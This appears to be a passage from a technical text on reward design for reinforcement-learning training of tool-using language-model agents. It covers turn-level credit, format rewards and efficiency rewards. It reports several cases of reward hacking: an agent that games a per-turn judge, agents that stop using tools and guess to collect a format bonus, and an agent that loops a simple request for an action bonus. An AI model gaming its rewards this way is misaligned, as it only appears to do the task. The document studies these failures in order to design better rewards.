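Credit for single turns worked much better in the experiments by Wei, Zeng and colleagues. Their simplest agent had two turns, one to search Wikipedia and one to answer a question. The search could earn a reward for a valid tool call and for results that contained the answer, and the final turn could earn a reward for an exact match. Their version of GRPO, called MT-GRPO, gives turn $k$ of $K$ the advantage

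$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^{I}_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^{O}$$

where $A^I_l$ compares the intermediate rewards at turn $l$, $A^O$ compares the final results and $\alpha$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With two turns, the search gets $A^I_1 + \alpha A^O$ and the answer gets $A^O$.

This agent answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. When the same rewards were summed and applied to the whole rollout, it answered only 33.5% correctly, so how credit was distributed made a large difference. With the outcome reward alone, the agent stopped using the search tool and answered no questions correctly.

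The method is practical only for short tasks. To compare intermediate rewards fairly, it samples $G$ actions from the same state at every turn before the last, which takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for a task with $K$ turns. With $G = 8$, a two-turn task needs 8 rollouts and a five-turn task needs 4,096.

PPO's learned value estimates avoid this problem. Wei, Zeng and colleagues had a large language model judge every turn and assigned the score to the turn's last token. PPO then gives earlier turns some credit for later rewards. Across seven sets of questions, this agent answered 44.7% correctly, compared with 43.2% for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone. The gain is small, but training was more stable, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 90% to nearly 100%.

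A third version treated each turn as a separate training example with its own reward. The agent learned to get high scores from the judge on each turn without getting closer to the answer, and it answered only 29.3% of the questions correctly.

In the successful versions, each turn received credit for its own quality and for what came later. The judge and the check on search results added information about the early turns, while the concentrated credit in the shop added none and took credit away from the lookups. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who gave each turn credit for all the progress that followed it. On BFCL V3, this did at least as well as spreading an equal total over all turns, because lookups come before the change they make possible.

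In their simulations, where each step depended on the ones before, concentrated credit beat uniform credit only if the check could assess about 80% of the necessary steps. The shop's database comparison covers 12 to 20%, and the checker in BFCL V3 covers about 40%. The safest starting point for a task like the keyboard exchange is therefore to give every turn the outcome advantage and add step scores, as iStar does. MT-GRPO's discount needs care in long rollouts because, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the first of 20 turns gets only 14% of the outcome advantage.

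Good step scores may still help in customer service. Zhang reports that TARL, which has a judge score each turn, raised the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6% over other reinforcement learning methods, although TARL also added mathematics problems to the training tasks. A designer can test whether such a gain comes from identifying the right turns by shuffling the step scores among the turns of each rollout and training again. If the agent does just as well, the scores are not identifying the turns that matter.

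### A plausible score is not a causal effect

None of the four kinds of score measures how much a turn changed the result. AgentPRM predicts success, iStar and the progress advantage compare probabilities, information gain measures a model's confidence in an answer, and a judge gives an opinion. Zhang argues that all four are proxies for a turn's causal effect unless someone has checked them against an experiment.

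The experiment compares what the agent did with an alternative from the same starting point. Its result is the average difference

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{action taken}) - R(\text{alternative}) \mid \text{same state}\big]$$

To measure the effect of asking for confirmation, a designer would restore the database, the conversation and the simulated customer to the moment before the question. The agent would then ask in half of the continuations and make the exchange immediately in the other half. Zhang shows that the average difference between the halves is an unbiased estimate of the effect if both continue under the same rules. The effect depends on the alternative chosen and on how the agent behaves afterwards, so a turn has no single causal effect.

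Recorded rollouts can't replace this experiment. Suppose the agent asks more questions when a customer's request is vague, and vague requests fail more often. Questions will then appear mostly in failed rollouts, even if each one made success more likely. A reward based on correlations, such as the one in Iterative Reward Calibration, would penalise them. Zhang gives an example in which two situations produce the same texts, actions and rewards, but the action helps in one and does harm in the other, so nobody could tell from the records which situation produced them.

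Measuring every turn this way would take far too much compute. If exchanges succeed 70% of the time after a question and 80% of the time without one, it takes about 150 continuations of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. It is more realistic to run the experiment on a small sample of turns and check whether the scores that need less compute agree with the results. A simulated shop makes this fairly easy because the designer can copy the database. Some continuations should repeat the same action to show how much results vary by chance.

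Even a perfect measurement would show only how a turn affects the reward. In this example, asking for confirmation lowers the outcome reward by 0.1 on average, so an accurate step score would discourage asking.

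## Rewarding correct format

The rewards described so far assume that the agent's tool calls run, but a missing bracket made one of rollout D's calls fail. A format reward checks only for such errors, not whether the call is a good idea, so rollout B, which exchanges the keyboard without asking, passes just as A does.

### What the check covers

To call a tool, the agent typically writes an opening marker, the tool's name and arguments in a standard notation such as JSON, and a closing marker. A program checks that both markers are present, that the text between them parses, and that no required field, such as an order number, is missing. *SAW* (2026) gives 1 point to an output with all the necessary parts in the right order and 0 to any other, in addition to a correctness score from −3 to 3. *Tool-R0* (2026) divides the point into 0.3 for the marker, 0.3 for text that parses and 0.4 for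 a usable call, so that a model gets some reward before it learns the whole syntax.

An outcome reward can also teach syntax, but only through rollouts that succeed. If the agent never writes a valid exchange call, every rollout earns 0, even if it chose the right keyboard. Small models often have this problem. In *MCP Bridge* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025), 21.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's outputs before training contained no readable tool call. Even an agent that writes 95% of its calls correctly gets through 12 calls without a mistake only 54% of the time.

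### Bonus, penalty, hard condition or rejection

A designer can add a small bonus for rollouts with no format errors, subtract a penalty for malformed calls, or make correct format a condition for any reward. The designer can also leave format out of the reward and let the tool return an error. The choice matters most for an agent that makes a malformed call, reads the error message, corrects the call and completes the exchange.

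| Treatment | Clean success | Clean failure (C) | Malformed call, then failure (D) | Malformed call, corrected, then success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1 for a clean rollout | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward of −1, and the rollout ends | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hard condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool returns an error, agent may retry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the −1 or the hard condition, the agent gets no credit for recovering from an error, a useful skill in a real shop. Some systems mix these treatments. For example, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives 0.2 for output that parses, up to 0.3 for the right tool names and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, but sets the whole reward to 0 if the output doesn't parse.

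Under GRPO, a bonus of 0.1 for clean rollouts is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 for the others, because the rewards differ only by a constant. If every rollout in a group incurs the same penalty, each gets an advantage of 0, so the group provides no training signal. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ends a rollout at its first invalid call with a reward of −1, and if all four rollouts in a group end this way, it gives each an advantage of −0.5 instead.

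### Evidence that format rewards help

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained search agents with and without a format reward. Their formula lists four cases, but it amounts to a weighted sum:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\,f$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer, $f$ is 1 for correct format, and both are otherwise 0. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The table shows how many percentage points the format reward added to the average score on seven sets of questions. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow requests.

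| Size and algorithm | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | +8.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | +7.0 | −1.7 |
| 7 billion, PPO | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | +7.0 | −1.8 |
| 14 billion, PPO | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| 14 billion, GRPO | +2.9 | +2.5 |

The format reward raised scores by an average of 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruction-tuned ones, so the paper's claim that it consistently improves performance holds at best for base models. The smallest base model gained most on questions that need several searches. With PPO, its score rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, a set of such questions, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on the simpler Natural Questions.

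Jin and colleagues also report that a larger $\lambda$ made training converge faster. However, their curves show the training reward, which includes the format points, so part of the speed-up may come from the agent earning those points. A small $\lambda$ had little effect on the final scores, and a very large one lowered them.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SSRL* that a format reward helped instruction-tuned models as well, with $\lambda$ = 0.1. Their model writes both the search queries and the search results from memory, so no tool can reject a malformed query. The format reward must have helped in some other way. It may have kept the reasoning organised, since the outputs grew much longer without it.

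Making correct format a strict condition for reward can also work. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter search agent that earned a reward of 1 only if every step was well formed and the final answer was right, minus a small penalty for repetitive searches. Without the format condition, accuracy on 266 difficult questions stayed near 8%. With it, accuracy rose steadily and was about 2 points higher. That difference is only about five questions, and the comparison seems to rest on one run with the condition and one without, but the gap persisted across checks at six stages of training.

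In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, removing the format penalty lowered four of the 35-billion-parameter agent's eight scores and raised the other four, and the average fell only from 53.4 to 52.2. The score fell from 67.3 to 58.9 on WebArena, which tests the use of websites, and from 49.2 to 40.8 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer. It rose from 54.7 to 61.0 on ClawEval and from 26.3 to 30.9 on Agents' Last Exam. Wang and colleagues suspect that format matters most for agents that click and type in graphical interfaces. This fits the two large drops, but not the result on CUA-Gym, another benchmark for graphical interfaces, where the score hardly changed.

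A format reward can also help a model decide whether to call a tool. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the format reward lowered accuracy on When2Call, a test of whether a model uses tools at the right time, from 80.8% to 75.9%. Removing the reward for the decision itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 72.5%.

### Soft and strict checks

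*Search-P1* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) compared a soft format check with a strict one and with none. The soft check gives 0.1 points to an output whose format is fully correct and 0.05 to one whose format is flawed but which still contains a search result and an answer. Any other output gets a total reward of 0. The strict check sets the total reward to 0 for any formatting error. Accuracy rose fastest with the soft check. The strict check produced almost no reward early in training because the agents made so many formatting errors.

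Across eight sets of questions, the format reward raised the average share of correctly formatted outputs from 81% to 93% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 69% to 83% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The 0.1-point bonus for correct format may not be the main cause, because the published algorithm multiplies it by a weight of 0.1. Correct format therefore adds only 0.01 to the reward, compared with 0.6 for a right answer. Giving unusable outputs a total reward of 0 probably has more influence.

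*DeepDive* succeeded with a strict format check probably because Lu and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate 858 successful rollouts. Even so, their agent took about 36 turns per question, so a low error rate per turn could still spoil many rollouts. If it formatted 99% of turns correctly, about 70% of rollouts of that length would be free of format errors, but at 95% only 16% would be. A designer who wants a strict check should therefore measure the share of rollouts without format errors rather than the share of correctly formatted turns.

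### When guessing is safer than acting

A format reward can also discourage the agent from using its tools. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model can request more frames from any part of a video before answering. When they added a format reward about as large as the reward for a right answer, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. They explain that an immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earns the format reward, whereas each request risks a formatting error and a reward of 0.

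Suppose a right answer earns 1, correct format earns a bonus $b$, and a malformed request ends the rollout with 0. A guess is always well formed and is right with probability $g$, so it earns $g + b$ on average. An agent that requests frames avoids formatting errors with probability $v$ and then answers correctly with probability $a$, so it earns $v(a + b)$. Requesting frames earns more only if

$$b < \frac{va - g}{1 - v}$$

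In an invented example, guesses are right 25% of the time and answers after a clean series of requests are right 50% of the time. A guess then earns 1.25 on average with a bonus of 1, and 0.35 with a bonus of 0.1.

| Share of clean rollouts, $v$ | Requesting frames, $b = 1$ | Requesting frames, $b = 0.1$ | Bonus must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.125 |
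| 80% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 0.54 | 2 |

The limit is tightest early in training, when the agent makes the most mistakes. By the time a bonus of 1 would be harmless, the agent may have stopped requesting frames and so be unable to learn how useful they are. At 50%, no bonus is small enough, and the agent needs demonstrations or easier syntax first. The same limit applies to a penalty of size $b$ for malformed rollouts. In Jin and colleagues' formula, $\lambda$ = 0.4 is equivalent to a bonus of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, times the reward for a right answer.

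In the shop, $g$ is 0 because the model can't exchange a keyboard by guessing. The safe option is to make no calls and tell the customer that the exchange is impossible. If 54% of rollouts that attempt the exchange are clean and 60% of those clean rollouts succeed, the bonus must stay below 0.71. If only 10% of the clean rollouts succeed, the limit is 0.12. The designer should measure $v$, $a$ and $g$ on the model before training and keep the bonus well below the limit, since all three are estimates.

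The limit applies to average rewards, and GRPO can undo it by dividing by the standard deviation. If three rollouts guess wrongly in the correct format and a fourth makes a malformed request, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 however small the format bonus is. A hard condition avoids this because all four rollouts earn 0.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward, but an invalid request still ended the rollout, so the model could no longer earn the reward for a right answer. They also tried to encourage requests with a bonus for each kind of action. The model then repeated the same simple request in a loop until they gave the bonus only when the final answer was right. *MATCH* (2026) makes it less attractive to play safe by skipping tool calls. It combines a small format weight with a fixed penalty for leaving out a required call, which only works if the designer knows which tasks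 need one.

### Telling a format gain from a gain in ability

After training with a format reward, a higher score may mean only that the checker can read more of the agent's outputs. Suppose 60% of an agent's rollouts are correctly formatted before training and half of those succeed, so the success rate is 30%. After training, 95% are correctly formatted and 52% of those succeed, which raises the success rate to 49%. Better formatting alone would have raised it to 47.5%, so about 90% of the gain comes from format. That gain is still valuable to the shop, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses keyboards better.

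A more direct test is to train a second copy of the model on the format reward alone. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained this way on mathematics performed about as well as one trained on correct answers for the first 15 steps. The paper attributes about 85% of this early improvement to format. After that, the format-only model barely improved, even with more than 100 steps of training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses a format-only run as its control. Its method generally did better than the control, which suggests that the model learned more than format.

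Ahmadi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on tool calls. They trained two models with four variants of GRPO and measured how well the tools the models called matched the correct ones on 300 tasks. The table gives the average score over the four variants.

| Reward in training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| Format only | 64.7 | 71.6 |
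| Choice of tool only | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| Both | 65.1 | 72.0 |

Rewarding the right choice of tool as well as correct format gained only 0.4 points over rewarding format alone, so any improvement in the smaller model was probably mostly due to format. The larger model hardly improved. Ahmadi and colleagues report the best variant for each reward, which makes the gains look bigger, at 4.7 and 1.8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

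Rescoring is less work than another training run. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) applies one fixed answer extractor to outputs from before and after training, and also tests both models with a prompt that asks for the required format. It does this only where the extractor finds an answer in at least half of each model's outputs. Rescoring alone isn't enough for an agent, because a malformed call changes everything that follows. The designer can instead run both versions of the agent with a tool server that repairs small errors, such as a missing bracket. Any remaining difference is mostly due to ability.

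### When to lower or drop the reward

If most rollouts contain a malformed call before training, a few hundred demonstrations are a better start than a large format reward. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, leaving out the demonstrations lowered the average score by 5.3 points, and leaving out the format penalty lowered it by 1.2. A small bonus or a soft check is useful when the agent knows the syntax but still often gets it wrong. Once nearly all rollouts are free of format errors, the designer can lower the bonus in steps and check whether the errors return.

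A model that already follows the format usually needs no format reward, as the results for instruction-tuned models suggest. Without one, the tool still rejects malformed calls, and the outcome reward still discourages errors that make the task fail. Keeping the bonus can do harm. If all eight rollouts in a group complete the exchange but one loses the bonus because of a harmless typo, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update discourages everything in it, including the question to the customer. A designer can limit the damage by leaving out the division by the standard deviation or, as Wang and colleagues do, by applying the update for a format error only to the turn that contains it.

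## Rewarding efficiency

An agent can format every call correctly and still make too many of them. Rollout A takes 12 calls to complete an exchange that B completes in six, yet both receive the same outcome reward. An efficiency reward favors whichever successful rollout uses fewer resources, but it can also discourage extra work that was worthwhile.

### What there is to save

*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's cost into the tokens it generates and what it spends on tools, memory and retries. Tool results add further cost because they stay in the conversation and the model processes them again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.5-9B on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Per question, the model made 8.3 tool calls and wrote about 1,900 tokens. The tools returned 13,100 tokens, and the model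 processed 104,400 tokens over all its turns. Reading a token costs much less than writing one, but an unnecessary call early in a rollout still makes every later turn more expensive.

Saving one resource can mean using more of another. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split mathematics problems among other models and tools. It took 529 seconds and used 55,063 tokens per problem when it could make calls in parallel, compared with 660 seconds and 46,801 tokens when it had to make them one at a time. A designer therefore has to know whether the computing bill, fees for outside tools or customers' waiting time matters most before choosing what to count.

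### Why outcome rewards lead to waste

An outcome reward alone doesn't penalize tool calls, so the agent can expect more reward from searching again if that raises the chance of success even slightly. The original form of GRPO adds to the problem because it averages over tokens, which weakens the penalty for each token in a long failure. Partial credit can also make the problem worse. Abdelaziz and colleagues point out that a reward for covering the required calls encourages an agent to make every call that might be required.

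To find out how much of this work is unnecessary, Ye and colleagues collected 221 GAIA rollouts from the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5. A third model marked each call that the agent could have left out or merged with a neighbouring one. It marked 68% of all calls, and at least one call in 82.8% of the rollouts. The larger model did only slightly better.

The most common kind of waste was a call that returned nothing new, which appeared in 91% of the wasteful rollouts. Repeated calls appeared in 63%, and in 42% the agent overlooked a useful clue and searched elsewhere. The rarer kinds were associated with more errors. Of the rollouts with repeated calls, 68% ended in a wrong answer, as did 74% of those with overlooked clues, compared with 42% of those with calls that returned nothing new. In one rollout of 20 calls, a link to the right World Bank table appeared in six sets of search results,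 but the agent never opened it.

The 68% probably overstates what a better agent could have avoided, since a search that finds nothing looks unnecessary only in hindsight. An agent can also make more calls as it improves. When Lu and colleagues trained their search agent with reinforcement learning, its turns per question rose from 33 to 36 on a set of very hard questions, and its accuracy rose from 7.5% to 12.0%.

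### A flat cost per call

The simplest efficiency reward subtracts a fixed cost $\kappa$ for each of the $n$ calls in a rollout:

$$R = c - \kappa n$$

Here $c$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $\kappa = 0.1$, giving up immediately scores higher than a correct exchange that took 12 calls.

| Rollout | Calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange (B) | 6 | 0.4 |
| Correct exchange (A) | 12 | −0.2 |
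| Gives up after one lookup | 1 | −0.1 |
| Gives up immediately | 0 | 0 |

A smaller penalty per call puts these rollouts in the right order. If the agent can make at most 20 calls and each call is penalized by 0.04, every success earns at least 0.2 and no failure earns more than 0. But the agent doesn't know in advance whether an attempt will succeed. A 12-call attempt incurs a penalty of 0.48, so giving up at the start has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 48%, and the agent would learn to abandon these harder tasks.

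As with progress rewards, when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives even a tiny penalty full effect. If four failed rollouts took 2, 6, 8 and 12 calls, their advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39 for any positive $\kappa$, so the update teaches the agent to fail in fewer calls.

Lu and colleagues penalize only repetition. Their reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus $0.1\,S$, where $S$ is the average similarity between all pairs of search queries in the rollout. The similarity of two queries is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Clicky keyboard switches" and "clicky keyboard price" share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. Since $S$ is at most 1, a successful rollout always receives at least 0.9.

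With this penalty, their agent made about 14% fewer calls. They also report about 20% higher accuracy late in training, which would be about five of the 266 questions at their final accuracy. They say the agent still searched too much. Because $S$ is an average, the agent can reduce the penalty by making another pointless search. Two identical queries have an $S$ of 1, but adding an unrelated third query lowers it to 1/3.

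### Budgets with some slack

A penalty that starts only above a budget leaves room for reasonable exploration. Abdelaziz and colleagues derive the budget from the number of calls in the reference solution, $n_{\text{ref}}$, and add half as many again:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5\cdot\frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

If the reference solution takes four calls, the budget is six, and an agent that makes 12 calls gets −0.5. This term has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so the six extra calls lower the total by only 0.075.

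The slack mattered more than the penalty, since a budget that allowed no extra calls was worse than no budget. Without the penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 29.0 to 25.0 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use, and hardly changed on τ²-bench. With the penalty but no slack, its score fell from 29.0 to 22.4 on BFCL and from 28.6 to 25.5 on τ²-bench. These are single training runs, though, and in another experiment the same model's BFCL score changed by 6.4 points just because a different model had written the training data.

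Yuan and colleagues tested budgets of different sizes, measured in cost units. Most calls to another model count as 1 unit, a call that samples four solutions counts as 4, and plain searches and code runs count as 0. The agent earns the full cost reward up to the target, after which the reward gradually falls to 0 at twice the target.

| Target (cost units) | Accuracy on mathematics | Tokens per problem |
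|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.20% | 47,200 |
| 8 | 82.34% | 55,063 |
| 12 | 83.05% | 58,900 |
| 16 | 83.18% | 62,300 |

Cutting the target from 8 to 4 reduced token use by 14% but lowered accuracy by 3.14 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the agent had become too cautious to check its results with a second tool. Each increase above 8 improved accuracy only slightly. A sweep like this shows designers where accuracy starts to fall, which is hard to predict.

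This reward adds separate terms for success and efficiency, each worth up to 1 point, so an agent can earn efficiency points even when it fails. A failed run that stays within its budgets therefore earns as much from these two terms as a successful run that uses more than twice its budgets.

### Comparing with the shortest success

Some methods need no budget because they take their standard from the other rollouts in the group. The best known is OTC-PO, which compares each rollout's calls with the fewest that any correct rollout in its group needed. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, use the same standard but relax it on hard tasks:

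$$\tilde{R}_i = \big[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(n_i - n_{\min})}\big]\,R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward, $n_i$ is the number of calls, $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct rollout, and $d$ is the share of the group that failed. In the keyboard example, $n_{\min}$ is 6 and $d$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, rollout A receives 0.77 and B receives 1. A would receive only 0.55 if every rollout in the group had succeeded, and 0.94 if seven eighths had failed. The penalty for extra calls therefore stays small until the agent can do the task reliably.

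This kind of multiplication works only if rewards are never negative. Chen, Tang and colleagues give −1 for bad format, so a malformed rollout with many calls is penalized less than a malformed one with few calls.

They also switch off the tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts to find out whether the model can answer without them. On questions that require knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 2.08 tool calls and an F1 score of 51.6, compared with 2.87 calls and 46.8 for ordinary GRPO. On mathematics, both agents made about one call per problem. The method also changes how much weight individual tokens get in the update, so the efficiency reward may not be responsible for the higher scores. Reinforce++, an algorithm without any efficiency reward, made only 2.03 calls on the same knowledge questions, though its F1 score was 44.9.

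A standard taken from the group is only as good as the group's shortest correct rollout. In the shop example, that is rollout B, which never asked the customer. The standard also becomes stricter as the agent improves, and one lucky guess can reduce it to zero calls.

### Multiplying success by efficiency

CARE-PO fixes a budget for each task before training starts. A language model takes a successful rollout from an existing dataset, reduces it to the steps the answer depends on, and counts them. It also lists the evidence the agent must find in those steps. A second prompt checks that an agent could carry out the shortened plan. Ye and colleagues trained on 300 tasks with budgets of three to five calls, derived from rollouts that had used seven to twelve calls.

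The reward multiplies a value for the result by a factor for efficiency:

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + \lambda\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big]$$

$$u = \frac{n + n_{\text{rep}}}{B} + (1 - E)$$

The variable $u$ is the number of budgets the rollout has used. It counts each repeated call twice, because $n_{\text{rep}}$ counts the repeats again. $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the tool results, and missing half of it is penalized as much as using half a budget of calls. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so the efficiency factor stays between $1-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. A failed rollout gets partial credit for its evidence, up to $b$.

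The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, with no repeated calls.

| Result | Calls | Budget | Evidence found | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 10 | All | 1.23 |
| Success | 5 | 3 | All | 0.71 |
| Success | 20 | 3 | All | 0.50 |
| Success by a lucky guess | 0 | 3 | None | 1.00 |
| Failure | 5 | 10 | All | 0.37 |
| Failure | 0 | 3 | None | 0 |

Five calls are too many for a task that needs three, but not for one that needs ten. If the budget is wrong, the pressure to use fewer calls will be too strong or too weak, but fewer calls will still score higher when the result and evidence are the same. An agent that gives up immediately gets no reward, so the reward doesn't encourage it to avoid hard tasks.

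To keep every failure below every success, the best possible failure, worth $b(1+\lambda)$, must earn less than the worst possible success, worth $1-\lambda$. This requires

$$b < \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 1/3 for $\lambda = 0.5$. The largest value that Ye and colleagues use is 0.30, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.50.

As with progress rewards, an efficiency reward can rank single rollouts correctly and still favour a less reliable agent on average. Suppose a task has a budget of 3 calls. A careful agent makes five calls and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hasty one makes two and succeeds 60% of the time. Both find all the evidence. Leaving out partial credit, the careful agent averages 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64 and the hasty one 0.6 × 1.16 = 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the careful agent would average 0.85 and the hasty one 0.62. A shop that values a correct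 exchange far more than a few saved lookups should therefore choose a small $\lambda$.

### One model with two effort settings

Ye and colleagues let the user set the agent's effort to low or high with a tag in the prompt. The reward uses $\gamma = 1.5$ for low effort and $\gamma = 0.67$ for high effort, so close to the budget, the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort. The high setting also gives more partial credit for evidence.

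They tested the agents three times on 165 GAIA questions. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls.

| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
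| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

CARE-PO reduced the number of calls at every model size, and the success rate fell only for the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, by a negligible 0.4 points. But that was also the only size at which high effort gave a higher success rate than low effort. With the largest model, low effort used fewer calls and solved more tasks, so the effort tag did not offer the intended choice between the two.

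The different penalties may also matter less than the wording of the tag. When Ye and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model with the same penalty at both settings, the tag still changed the number of calls by 0.8, compared with 1.0 in the full method. Without training, the low-effort tag reduced calls by 1.25 and lowered success by 3.2 points, while training reduced calls by 4.8.

More than half of this reduction came from rollouts that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which had ended in a wrong answer. The share of rollouts reaching the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The agent also made 57.5% fewer calls on 37 questions that it answered correctly in every test before and after training.

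Training agents to save calls worked less well on simpler questions. Ye and colleagues tested the agents on four other question sets, where most questions require combining only two facts. The 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four at both effort settings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. On Bamboogle, the low-effort agent averaged half a call per question, so it answered at least half of the questions without looking anything up. The other two model sizes showed no significant losses. An agent that has learned to save calls on long tasks may therefore need a separate test on short ones, where there are fewer calls to cut.

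### How an agent stops using its tools

OTC-PO's result for the largest model comes from a version saved partway through training. After step 300 of 500, the agent's tool calls fell to an average of 0.01 per rollout. When Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 steps, their OTC-PO agent again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training fell too.

Such a collapse would probably begin with a question that the model can answer from memory. If one rollout answers correctly without a search, it sets the standard at zero calls, and every rollout that searched scores lower. As this happened on more questions, the agent would guess more often. Once every rollout in a group makes no calls, GRPO has no example to show whether searching helps, and the agent can't easily relearn to search.

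CARE-PO counters this with the evidence term and an extra rollout in each group. The algorithm takes the successful rollout from which it derived the budget and adds it to the agent's own eight attempts. If all eight attempts fail without making a call, they earn 0, and the added rollout earns at least 0.5. After the usual division by the standard deviation, the added rollout has an advantage of +2.83 and each of the others has −0.35. If the added rollout scores below the group average, the algorithm sets that rollout's advantage to 0, so the agent never learns to avoid it.

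The 27-billion-parameter agent trained with CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per rollout. The experiment doesn't show which part of the method prevented the collapse. Without the evidence term in the cost, the 9-billion-parameter model made 4.0 calls instead of 3.4, with the same success rate. OTC-PO did not collapse at the two smaller sizes either, and those runs used a lower learning rate. With any method, a designer should plot the share of rollouts without calls during training and stop the run if it rises.

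### When an extra call is a check

Counting calls assumes that two successful rollouts differ only in cost. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, asked people whether they agree. In a simulated Chinese ride-hailing service, 24 models booked trips for a simulated customer. Annotators then read pairs of successful rollouts for the same task and chose the more efficient one. From 320 such choices, Han and colleagues fitted the score

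$$U = \text{success} \times 0.88^{\,e_{\text{calls}}} \times 0.78^{\,e_{\text{turns}}}$$

where $e_{\text{calls}}$ and $e_{\text{turns}}$ are the calls and messages to the customer beyond what human agents needed for the task. An extra message weighs about twice as much as an extra call, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.0 times.

On new tasks, the score predicted 91% of the choices between rollouts with different numbers of messages. When only the number of calls differed, it did no better than chance, because people preferred fewer calls in 11 pairs and more calls in the other 11. A second annotator agreed with the first on 78% of such pairs, so the choices were not random. Han and colleagues found that the extra calls were mostly verification in all 11 pairs where people preferred more calls.

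In one case, a customer who wanted a male, non-smoking driver changed the pickup time. One agent made five calls and lost the preference, while the other made ten and applied it again to both bookings. The five-call agent still passed the success check, and an efficiency reward would have raised its score despite the omission. In another case, an agent planning a sightseeing tour made 28 calls instead of 20, and 18 of them checked travel times between stops.

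CARE-PO's 9-billion-parameter agent also cut some useful work, since the labelling model labelled 21% of the calls it no longer made at low effort as necessary. Short rollouts do tend to be right more often. When Lu and colleagues' agent tried each question eight times, picking the answer that had taken the fewest calls raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 24.8%. This is probably because the agent stops early when it has found a convincing answer, and forcing it to stop early would not have the same effect.

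In the keyboard exchange, efficiency rewards favour the wrong rollout. Suppose CARE-PO's budget is six calls, the successful rollouts A and B find all the evidence, and C and D find none. A then earns 0.62, B earns 1, and C and D earn 0. With the outcome reward alone, A and B each had an advantage of +1, but now A's is +0.50 and B's is +1.39. In a group of two rollouts like A and two like B, A's advantage would be −1, and the update would discourage asking the customer. A penalty on turns or tokens has the same effect more directly, because the question takes up a turn.

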